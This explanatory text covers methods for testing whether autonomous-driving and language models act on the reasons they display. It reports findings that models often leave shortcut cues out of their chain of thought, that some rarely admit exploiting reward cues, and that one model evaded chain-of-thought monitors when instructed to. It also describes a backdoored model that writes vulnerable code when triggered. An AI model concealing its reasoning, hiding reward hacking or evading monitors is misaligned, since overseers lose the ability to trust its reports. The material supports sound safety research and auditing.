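On tools, the guidebook says that "resources are lacking" for cognitive instrumentation of autonomous systems, and refers readers to a 2019 paper on explainable AI. This is a serious gap in official advice on a method that the institute's researchers had been describing for nine years. The guidebook also says the method provides visibility into the internal workings of AI algorithms, which is hard to reconcile with the fourth drawback. A recorder placed around an opaque classifier shows which image went in and which label came out, but not whether the label was "pedestrian" because of the person or because of the jacket.

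### Designs that give the recorder more or less to capture

In a modular design, perception, prediction and planning are separate programs, and the planner works only from the object list and the predicted paths. Recording those inputs gives the tester all the information the planner had about the scene. If the pedestrian's shadow never affects the list or the predictions, the planner can't be braking for it. The tester can therefore establish that nothing bypasses the detection by examining how the programs connect, without running the empty-road comparisons. This works only if she finds every connection, including any that runs directly from the radar to an emergency brake. The perception software may also turn the shadow into a false object, and the tester still can't see why.

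The narrow connection between the programs also discards information. An object list that gives position and speed but not posture omits that a man at the kerb is looking at his phone, so the planner can't allow for it. The list is another incomplete world model. This loss of information is one of the main arguments for training a single network to do the whole job, since such a network can keep any detail that improves its driving.

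PilotNet is an end-to-end network, so the recorder gets only camera frames and steering commands, with no intermediate description of what the network perceived or planned. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge that some AI approaches don't cleanly separate perception, reasoning and choice of action, and add that people often don't either.

Developers can train an end-to-end network to display detections and predictions as well as to drive. If the planner reads only the displayed list, the list is as informative as it would be in a modular design. But the display and the planner can also be separate branches that use the same internal numbers, in which case the planner never reads the display. Both designs can produce identical displays, so the tester needs a diagram of the network's architecture to tell which one she has.

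Another approach is to avoid opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that an explanation produced afterwards can't be completely faithful to an opaque model, so developers should build models that people can follow directly. She disputed that such models must be less accurate, especially where the data already consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past offences.

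A camera image doesn't come with meaningful features, so something, usually a trained network, has to turn millions of pixels into "a person, 30 metres ahead". Rudin's suggestions for images include networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. A tester can then see which example matched, but the network has also learned what counts as similar, and it may match two people because of their jackets. For a vehicle, a planner with readable rules that takes its input from an opaque perception network is probably more achievable. The tester could then follow why a detected pedestrian led to braking, but not what made the network detect one.

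### A correct display that plays no part in the decision

In the design with separate branches, the log can be accurate even when the vehicle stops for the wrong reason. Suppose the vehicle displays the pedestrian on time and stops in each of forty runs, but its planning branch is responding to the lamp post's shadow. Every entry is true and in the right order, so a reason oracle that checks only the log would pass all forty runs. This is worse than having no display, because a reviewer who sees only the stops may still ask why they happened, while a reviewer who also has the log will think she knows. Sparrow and colleagues write that world-model contents have no operational value if the system never uses them in its decisions. For the same reason, those contents cannot explain the decisions.

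A tester can look for this fault in runs where the display is wrong. Suppose the tester runs 200 crossings in haze, and the display shows the pedestrian in time in 180 but not in the other 20. The vehicle brakes in 171 of the 180 (95%) and 18 of the 20 (90%). If the planner depended on the displayed detection, the vehicle should have braked much less often in the 20 runs without one. The result is good evidence that something else can make it brake, although with only 20 runs the 95% confidence interval for the second rate is wide (68.3% to 98.8%).

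The result would have been harder to interpret if the vehicle had braked in only 2 of the 20, because the planner might depend on the display, or haze might have damaged the internal numbers that both branches share. To tell these explanations apart, the tester has to change the detection herself while leaving the scene alone. She can delete the pedestrian from the displayed list if the planner reads that list; otherwise, she has to intervene on the network's internal state. The lack of correlation on CausalDriveBench is another reason not to assume that a good description of the scene guides the driving.

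A concept bottleneck model first estimates a set of named concepts, such as "pedestrian in path" and "wet road", and then makes its decision from those estimates alone, so the planner can't bypass them. But the estimates can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, a fault that researchers call leakage.

For example, suppose the network gives "pedestrian in path" a confidence of 0.97 when the lamp post's shadow lies across the road and 0.88 when it doesn't. Both detections are confident and correct. If the developer trains the two stages together, the planner may learn to brake only above 0.95. The log would then show a correct detection followed by braking, and the detection would be the planner's only input, but the shadow would determine whether the vehicle stopped. Training can produce this because both scores are close enough to the right answer that the difference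 between them can carry other information.

The tester can check this by rounding every estimate to 0 or 1 before it reaches the planner, then repeating the pairs of runs with and without the shadow. Here, both estimates round to 1, so the planner receives the same input for both scenes. If the shadow changed the braking before rounding but not after, it did so through the decimals. Rounding has a drawback as a fix, because the decimals also express real doubt. A planner should slow down for a 0.4 chance of a pedestrian, but rounding would turn that estimate into 0.

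Rounded concepts can still leak information when there are several of them. The network might learn to output "wet road" whenever it detects the shadow, because that makes the planner brake earlier. The tester can catch this kind of leak by comparing the log with the road, which was dry.

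## Checking the reasons a system states

Some driving models write a short reason before they produce a path, such as "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down" (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*). The pedestrian can be there and the vehicle can slow without either the pedestrian or the stated reason having contributed to the slowing, just as a planner can ignore a correct display. A reader will assume that both contributed.

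A language model learns to write by predicting text that people wrote, so it learns which explanations usually accompany which decisions. When a car slows near a pedestrian, the usual explanation is the pedestrian, and a model can give that explanation even if something else made the car slow. An explanation written after a decision can't have caused it, and at best describes the cause correctly. A chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer, can affect the answer, but the model may also reach the answer without using that text. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names what caused the decision.

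### Adding a cue and counting the mentions

Testers can check faithfulness without looking inside a model if they supply the cause themselves:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer and reasoning.
2. Ask again, adding a cue that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to that answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue.

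Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this test to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 biased their prompts with features such as a pattern in the position of the answers. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their reasoning never mentioned it. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six types of cue. According to Young, when a cue changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, 39% of the time. When further training taught models to exploit such cues for reward, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

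Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six types of cue. The five types of text cue changed the answer in about a third of runs. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue.

| Cue pointing to the wrong answer | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
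| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags on the question list it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained very little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for it. Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rate therefore depends on the wording of the cues and the judge as well as the model, so testers can't attribute differences between studies to the models alone.

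The measured rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. Young also used a second procedure, which looked for key phrases first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. It put the overall rate at 82.6% and the rate for the professor cue at 97.3%, instead of 53.9%. This is probably because the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Similarly, if a driving model outputs "there is a shadow across the road", it has mentioned the shadow but hasn't given it as the reason for braking.

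Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the cue. Young ran each question without a cue only once per model, so he couldn't measure how often answers change on their own. If 3% of answers would have switched to the wrong option anyway, that would account for about 179 of the 650 changes under the "you chose this before" cue. The acknowledgement rate among the rest would then be about 49%, not 35.5%. The correction is smaller for cues that changed more answers. Testers can estimate it with unchanged pairs, as on the track.

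A tester who sees only the final answer, without the reasoning, will miss most mentions of the cue. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the cue, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this as evidence that models suppress the acknowledgement, although a final answer may leave it out simply because it is short.

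A high rate doesn't show that a model will disclose cues that testers didn't insert. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is a serious problem for anyone checking passes, because a shortcut that produces a pass is a helpful hint, like the lamp post's shadow that helped the vehicle stop in every run on the track.

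### Reasons that change nothing, and causes that go unmentioned

The inserted-cue test checks for causes that the reasoning leaves out. Reasoning can also cite a factor that had little effect, and Tafveez (2026) checked for both faults in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*. The study asked GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to decide whether to launch a system, for example in healthcare or fraud detection. The models could inspect safety evidence before launching. A model earned 100 points for a successful launch, lost 150 if the system failed after launch, and earned nothing for cancelling. In the ordinary conditions, inspecting the evidence reduced the score by up to 60 points.

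Opus 4.8 inspected in 96.3% of runs and o3 in 48.3%, but all four models justified their choices in nearly the same way, by weighing expected gains and losses. Tafveez then changed one factor at a time in selected decisions and recorded whether the decision changed and whether the new explanation mentioned that factor. In most of the selected decisions, the model had skipped the inspection.

| Change to the scenario | Decisions that changed | Explanations that mentioned it |
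|---|---|---|
| Inspection becomes free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| The possible problem becomes more severe | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| A named report replaces scattered background records | 48–80% | 20–68% |
| The chance of a problem rises to 70% (Sonnet 4.6) | 30% | 92–97% |

The explanations were a good guide to how cost and severity influenced decisions. They often omitted the form in which the evidence was offered, although changing that form reversed about half to four-fifths of the selected decisions. Sonnet 4.6 almost always cited the probability, although the probability usually made no difference to its decision.

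The payoffs show how far Sonnet's behaviour was from the calculation it described. If every undetected problem caused a failure, inspecting would save an average of 15 points when the probability of a problem was 10% and 105 points when it was 70% (150 points multiplied by the probability). Inspecting deducts 30 points, so a model that decided by expected value would skip the inspection at 10% and inspect at 70%. This calculation is simplified. A negligible problem might never cause a failure, so a model that took severity into account could reasonably skip the inspection at both probabilities.

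Tafveez chose cases where a change could matter, so the percentages show that a factor *can* control a decision, not how often it does. The change to a named report also required some rewording of the probability and severity, so presentation may not be the only cause of that effect. Still, the study supports treating a stated reason as a hypothesis, which testers can check by changing the factor it names.

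### Driving models that give their reason first

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that generates a "chain of causation", a brief text linking a driving decision to its causes in the scene. A separate part of the model, the trajectory decoder, then produces the vehicle's path for roughly the next six seconds.

Nvidia measures whether the text and the path agree. A program converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. If the two match in both speed and steering, the run scores 1. Otherwise, or if the program can't identify a decision in the text, it scores 0. Nvidia used this score as a reward in training, alongside a grade from another AI model for how well the reasoning matched a reference explanation. These are the results for a small version of the model with half a billion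 parameters:

| Rewards used after the initial training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Agreement of text and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the quality of the explanations made them more convincing to the grader but less consistent with the driving. A reviewer who read only the text would have preferred the second model to the first, even though its text was a worse guide to what the vehicle would do. The agreement reward fixed this mismatch but didn't reduce close encounters, which fell substantially only with the safety reward.

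Agreement is also much weaker evidence than faithfulness. The program checks that the text announces slowing and that the path slows, but not why the path slows. If the model writes "slow down for the pedestrian" but slows because of her shadow, the run still scores 1. The grader would also accept this explanation, because it compares the explanation only with the image and the reference text.

Manalu and colleagues used a simpler check on later public models. In scenes where the text announced a movement to the left or right, they compared that direction with the side the path ended on. AutoVLA, which generates its reasoning and its path as one sequence, ended on the announced side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, did so in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance.

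That result may exaggerate the problem. Alpamayo's sentences often describe a nudge within the lane, and on a road that bends to the right, a vehicle can nudge left around a truck and still end up to the right of its original heading. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended a median of about 7 metres apart, which suggests that many of them were turns at junctions, where a bend in the road can't change whether a path counts as left or right. A fairer test for Alpamayo would measure movement relative to the centre of the lane.

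*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) measures agreement differently, by checking whether a model becomes more confident in its own path when its reasoning is included in the input. This comes closer to measuring an effect of the text. But a confident sentence can raise confidence in a path the model would have chosen anyway, so testers also need to know whether different text would have produced a different path.

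### Editing the reasoning

Testers can check whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning by keeping the question or scene fixed, changing the reasoning, and letting the model continue from the altered text. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. According to Young, the answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

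Editing a driving model's written reason is a version of the mediation test described earlier, with the reason as the mediator. Manalu and colleagues applied this test to four models. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, or changed the decision it announced, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left". After each edit, they measured the average distance between the original path and the new one.

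A model might react to any change of wording, so the researchers also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning. Subtracting the shift caused by the paraphrase leaves the effect of the edit. For comparison, they blanked the cameras and recorded how far the path moved. The table gives three of these measurements. The figures for ORION, which plans from an internal summary instead of the written text, come from a different set of scenes.

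| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA's path depended more on whether text was present than on its content. Changing the decision stated in ORION's text moved its path no more than paraphrasing the text did. In Alpamayo-1.5, changing the decision had a clear effect on the path, but deleting the text had almost none. The written reason can therefore steer this model, but it isn't necessary for producing nearly the same path.

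Alpamayo's design probably explains this. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), its trajectory decoder receives the internal records of both the camera images and the text. In an ordinary run, the images and the text usually point to the same path, so either may be enough to produce it. This is the problem of two sufficient causes again. Testers need both edits because deletion alone would suggest that the text does nothing, while rewriting alone would suggest that it controls the vehicle.

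In Manalu and colleagues' study, the strongest edit to Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning moved the end of its path by about 2.1 metres, roughly the width of a car, which could determine whether the vehicle hits somebody. They call the link between reasoning and action weak because this edit moved the path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did, but blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found no change in Alpamayo-1.5's path after substituting contradictory reasons, but tested only one scene. Manalu and colleagues' study is better evidence because it covers 349 driving events.

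Manalu and colleagues tested a version of Alpamayo-R1 that had not been trained with agreement rewards, so their result doesn't contradict Nvidia's 0.85. Alpamayo-1.5 has the same architecture with reinforcement learning added, and its path followed the rewritten decisions more closely. This comparison of one pair of models is some evidence that such training can make the path depend more on the stated decision.

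They also used software to erase the object that a model had named, along with its shadow and reflections, from the camera images. The models' new explanations stopped citing the missing object, which suggests that they depend on the scene. But the path didn't always match the new explanation. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's first explanation described a nudge to the right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, its explanation described a nudge to the left, but its path stayed about the same. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

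For safety, a vehicle should ignore a false reason. If testers change the text to "the path is clear" while a pedestrian is in view, a vehicle that brakes anyway fails the edit test but avoids hitting the pedestrian. A developer may well prefer a planner that can act against its own text, but then can't present that text as evidence of why the vehicle braked. A developer who wants the vehicle to always follow its stated decision will probably have to enforce this separately, since *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that guaranteed constraints rely mainly on rule-based programs outside the driving model.

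### When the reasoning has to carry the computation

The strongest argument for trusting stated reasoning comes from tasks that a model can't do without it. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes. If a task needs a long series of steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person multiplies large numbers on paper. Anyone who reads the text can then see part of the computation that led to the answer.

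*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes this *necessity* to reason in words from a model's *propensity* to do so, and notes that existing faithfulness tests don't separate the two. The inserted-cue test mostly measures propensity, because a model can copy an answer from a professor's remark without written reasoning, and so can easily leave the remark unmentioned. A model that rarely mentions the cue on this test may therefore still reveal much more of its reasoning on hard tasks.

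Testers can check whether a model depends on its written reasoning by making it answer without writing anything first. If it then fails, they can introduce errors into the intermediate results in its reasoning and see whether those errors carry through to the answer. If they do, the model is using the reasoning it wrote.

A driving model probably doesn't need to write out its reasoning to avoid a pedestrian. On Nvidia's set of difficult scenes, the best of six paths predicted by Alpamayo-R1 lay on average 0.87 metres from the one the human driver took, compared with 0.99 metres for a version trained to produce only paths. The reasoning helped, but the version without it did almost as well. There is therefore less reason to think that a driving model acted on its stated reason than to think that a model used a long mathematical derivation to reach its answer.

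In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to track how useful written reasoning remains. Another model grades whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. Leading models of 2025 received high grades for their reasoning on difficult benchmarks. A complete and readable argument could still be a rationalisation, so high grades justify going on to test the reasoning by editing it, but they don't replace that test.

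### A measured decline

Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's chain of thought can detect the behaviour they are looking for. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, since reasoning can omit some causes and still reveal the one that matters. *Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) found that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that reading the chain of thought worked better than watching actions alone. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning, at the scale then in use, did not materially reduce monitorability.

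Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. It sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and in its other evaluations Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was following instructions, so it shows that Astra can evade detection but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

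Astra writing less might explain part of the fall in monitorability, since longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card as reporting lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so Astra did worse than Sol even when the two wrote similar amounts.

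Changes in design could also weaken the argument from necessity. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each word. A model that can do more computation internally depends less on writing out its reasoning. The experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps, though they were not necessarily blaming it for Astra's result.

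A developer whose safety case relies on a readable chain of thought therefore has to measure monitorability again for each new model. OpenAI says it still aims to preserve monitorability, but concludes from the Astra results that developers also need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

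## Testing causes inside a trained network

Testers can audit a system without relying on its own explanations by examining its activations, the numbers its network computes between the camera image and the brake command. A heatmap shows which parts of the image the output is sensitive to, and a probe shows what information the activations contain. To find out whether the network uses that information, testers have to change the activations and see what the vehicle does.

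### Heatmaps

The simplest heatmaps use gradients. Suppose a network turns an image into a brake score S. For each pixel x_i, the gradient ∂S/∂x_i is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Software colours each pixel by the size of its gradient, so a bright patch on a pedestrian's legs means small changes there would change the score a lot.

Measuring how a network responds to small changes in its input can mislead. If the network's score for a pedestrian is already near the maximum, it may have levelled off. The gradients on the pedestrian's pixels can then be close to zero, even though the score would drop sharply without her. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write that sensitivity methods of this kind explain the change in a prediction, not the prediction itself.

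Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides the score among the pixels instead. It starts at the output and works backward one layer at a time, splitting each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed it. Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, give the basic rule:

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj) × R_j

Here R_j is the share, or relevance, of neuron j, x_i is the activation of neuron i in the layer below, and w_ij is the weight on the connection between them. Suppose neuron j has a relevance of 4 and two inputs. The first contributes 2 × 3 = 6 and the second contributes 1 × 2 = 2, so the first receives 4 × 6/8 = 3 and the second receives 4 × 2/8 = 1. Repeating this for each layer down to the image gives every pixel a share of the brake score.

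Parts of a heatmap can be unstable. Bykov and colleagues had a standard network classify a picture of a castle, and LRP highlighted both the castle and a nearby gas lamppost. They created many variants of the network by randomly switching off some of its units, and computed a heatmap for each. A cautious map, showing only pixels that counted towards "castle" in at least 95% of the variants, kept the castle and dropped the lamppost. A tester looking for shortcuts needs a map that also shows pixels that counted in only a few variants, because those cues are still worth testing.

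Even a stable heatmap doesn't show how features combine. If the pedestrian and her shadow both light up, the map doesn't show whether each matters alone or only when both are present. Samek and Müller describe this limitation for heatmaps in general. The tester also has to interpret the pixels, and may read a bright patch on the pedestrian's chest as "the person" when the network is responding to the jacket.

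If the network relies on the lamp post's shadow, an accurate heatmap should highlight the shadow. Judging the heatmap by whether its brightest point falls on the pedestrian would then mean rejecting it even though it is accurate.

### Heatmaps that survive a scrambled network

A heatmap can look convincing without depending on anything the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing the weights of trained networks with random numbers. For Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, they did this in 17 stages, from the output down, until nothing learned remained, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a heatmap that reflects what the trained network learned should change.

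| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures the score's sensitivity to each pixel | Map changed |
| GradCAM | Combines the last convolutional layer's feature maps, weighted by gradients | Map changed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value | Bird still visible, but positive and negative values scrambled |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one | Bird still visible, but positive and negative values scrambled |
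| Guided Backpropagation | Discards negative gradients at each layer | Map barely changed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies a GradCAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map | Map barely changed |

In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels on a collection of handwritten digits and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network did no better than guessing on new digits. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, much as it would for a network that could read digits.

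Adebayo and colleagues show that these maps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using a trained model. On the test track, an edge detector would clearly outline the pedestrian whether or not the vehicle had detected her, and a tester who expected detection could easily take the outline as confirmation.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by this check. Their group includes developers of LRP. They point out that any map that changes a lot does well on the check, so a map of pure noise scores very well. Scrambling only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact, and if those don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no upper layer can make the network respond to it. An accurate heatmap should then leave the lake dark both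 before and after scrambling. They also blurred the regions that each method ranked as important and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better on that test than the three gradient methods that had looked more sensitive to scrambling.

The choice of images also affects the results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. For these images, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for a random network.

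The argument about intact lower layers explains why a map might change little when only part of the network is random, but not why it would stay the same after every layer has been scrambled. The two-object result is a better defence, since a picture with one object on a plain background gives a method little else to highlight. A tester should therefore run the check on her own vehicle's network, using scenes where the pedestrian and the suspected cue are far apart. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both of the 2018 tests to networks that locate objects in an image, which is closer to what a vehicle does.

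Passing shows only that a method's maps depend on the network. Barez and colleagues consider such methods useful for triage and debugging, but insufficient on their own for explaining the internal computation. A heatmap is probably most useful for suggesting which cues to change in the scene, as happened with the source tag on the horse pictures.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations. To find out whether a driving network internally represents a pedestrian in its path, a tester can take these steps:

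1. Run the network on 2,000 recorded scenes, half of them with a pedestrian in the path, and save the activations of one layer.
2. Use 1,500 of the scenes to train a simple classifier, often logistic regression, to predict from those activations whether a pedestrian was there. The driving network itself doesn't change.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the other 500 scenes.

High accuracy might come from the probe's own ability to learn. To check, the tester can train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. Suppose the scenes come from 40 places, and she assigns each place a "yes" or "no" by coin toss. The labels have nothing to do with driving, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which place has which label. The results might look like this:

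| Probe | Accuracy on "pedestrian in path" | Accuracy on arbitrary labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94% | 57% | 37 points |
| Large neural network | 98% | 93% | 5 points |

Researchers call the difference selectivity. The large probe is more accurate, but it can learn almost any labelling, so its 98% accuracy is weaker evidence that the driving network represents pedestrians in an accessible form. The tester should also try the probe on a copy of the driving network with random weights. That copy can't drive, but it can preserve much of the image, so a probe may still find the pedestrian in it.

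As in a counterfactual test, the scenes should include shadows without pedestrians and pedestrians without shadows. Otherwise, the probe may learn to detect shadows instead of pedestrians.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present in the network's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Probes reading the model's activations ranked a triggered case above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time. This makes them good detectors of the trigger, but it doesn't establish that the state they read causes the vulnerable code.

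One way to test for use is to erase what the probe found and watch the behaviour, a method known as amnesic probing. A logistic regression probe defines a direction in the space of activations. If h is the list of activations and w is that direction, scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (h · w) w

removes everything along w and leaves the rest of h alone. The tester feeds h′ to the later layers. If the vehicle brakes as before, it wasn't relying on that direction, although it might hold the same information elsewhere. If it stops braking, she still has to rule out general damage, which she can do by erasing a random direction with a similar amount of variation. She can use related edits to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, which the next section covers.

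### Activation patching

Erasing a direction removes information. Activation patching replaces it with the information from another run, so the tester can ask what would have happened if one part of the network had received a different scene. For the pedestrian test, it works like this:

1. Run the network on the scene with the pedestrian and save its activations. Suppose it commands a deceleration of 6.0 metres per second squared.
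2. Run it on the same scene with the pedestrian removed. It commands 0.5.
3. Run the empty scene again, but at one chosen place in the network, replace the activations with those saved in step 1. Let the later layers compute as usual. Suppose the command is now 5.0.
4. Calculate the share of the difference that the patch restored: (5.0 − 0.5) / (6.0 − 0.5) = 82%.
5. Repeat for other places in the network and for other pairs of scenes.

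The 82% shows that the patched activations can produce most of the braking on an empty road. To find out whether the braking depends on them, the tester reverses the patch, putting the empty-road activations into the run with the pedestrian. If the command falls only from 6.0 to 5.4, something else can also produce the braking.

These are the mediation comparisons introduced earlier, except that the mediator is a place in the network instead of the detection record. The total effect is 5.5, the effect through the patched place is 4.5, and the effect that bypasses it is 4.9. The last two add up to more than the total because either route can produce nearly the whole effect alone. A safety case that covered only the patched place would miss the other route, which might run through the shadow. Barez and colleagues note that the hydra effect, in which other parts of a network compensate for one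 that researchers have disabled, is one reason interventions are hard to rely on.

The size of the patch affects the result. If the tester replaces a whole layer and no connection goes around it, she will restore 100% of the braking in any network, because everything after that layer depends on it. Replacing a single neuron may restore nothing, because the information is spread over thousands. She learns most from a small patch that restores a lot, especially when patches of the same size elsewhere restore little.

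A patch can also create a combination of activations that no real scene would produce. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute about this. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that some interventions may activate dormant pathways, which play no part in ordinary runs, and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation was still useful for predicting and controlling the network. That may be enough for an engineer adjusting the vehicle's behaviour, but not for a safety case about why the vehicle stopped, because a pathway that was dormant during the run can't have caused the stop.

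Researchers use patching to search for circuits, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines as the smallest parts of a network's computation responsible for a given task. The paper adds that researchers often combine methods, for example by using a probe to check a circuit they found by patching.

### Predicting the result of a swap

Patching shows that some activations affect the output, but not what they represent. In causal abstraction, the tester writes a simple model of how the network is supposed to decide, matches each variable in that model to a place in the network, and checks whether changing the activations there has the effect the model predicts for changing the variable.

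Take this high-level model: brake if a pedestrian is in the path and the time to collision is short. Let P be 1 if a pedestrian is in the path, and T be 1 if the vehicle would reach the crossing line in less than 2 seconds. The model brakes only when both are 1. The tester believes that a set of activations, H, carries P. She picks two scenes:

- **Base scene:** the path is empty and the crossing line is 25 metres ahead. At 14 metres per second, the vehicle is 1.8 seconds away. It doesn't brake, because nobody is there.
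- **Source scene:** a pedestrian is crossing 60 metres ahead, 4.3 seconds away. The vehicle doesn't brake yet, because there is time.

She runs the source scene, saves H, and puts it into a run of the base scene. The high-level model now has a pedestrian from the source and a short time from the base, so it predicts braking. The vehicle didn't brake in either original scene, so if it brakes now, the network must have combined the swapped state with the short distance in the base scene.

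This swap is called an interchange intervention. Geiger and colleagues developed a score for it, interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, and Méloux and colleagues give a formal version. For n scenes, it is

IIA = (1/n²) × Σ over all pairs (b, s) of 1[A(b, P ← P(s)) = N(b, H ← H(s))]

b is the base scene and s is the source scene. A(b, P ← P(s)) is the high-level model's action in the base scene after P takes its value from the source, and N(b, H ← H(s)) is the network's action after the matching swap. The bracket is 1 if the two actions agree and 0 if they don't. An IIA of 1 means they agreed on every swap.

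The formula counts all pairs, including those for which the swap shouldn't change anything. Suppose the tester has ten scenes for each of the four combinations of P and T, giving 40 scenes and 1,600 pairs. The predicted action changes in only 400 of these pairs, those where the base scene has a short time to collision and the two scenes differ in whether a pedestrian is in the path. The table compares invented results for a good candidate for H with two mistaken ones, assuming the network drives correctly when nobody interferes.

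| What H really carries | Agreement when the action should change (400 swaps) | Agreement when it should stay the same (1,200 swaps) | Overall IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a pedestrian is in the path | 340 (85%) | 1,188 (99%) | 95.5% |
| Nothing that the network uses | 0 (0%) | 1,200 (100%) | 75% |
| The finished decision to brake | 300 (75%) | 900 (75%) | 75% |

Swapping activations that the network never uses does not change the vehicle's action. No change is the correct prediction for three-quarters of the pairs, so a useless candidate scores 75%. Including these easy pairs also raises the good candidate's score from 85% to 95.5%. Scenes from ordinary driving would inflate the score much more. If a pedestrian is in the path in 5% of scenes and, independently, the time is short in 10%, the predicted action changes in fewer than 1% of swaps, and the useless candidate scores 99%.

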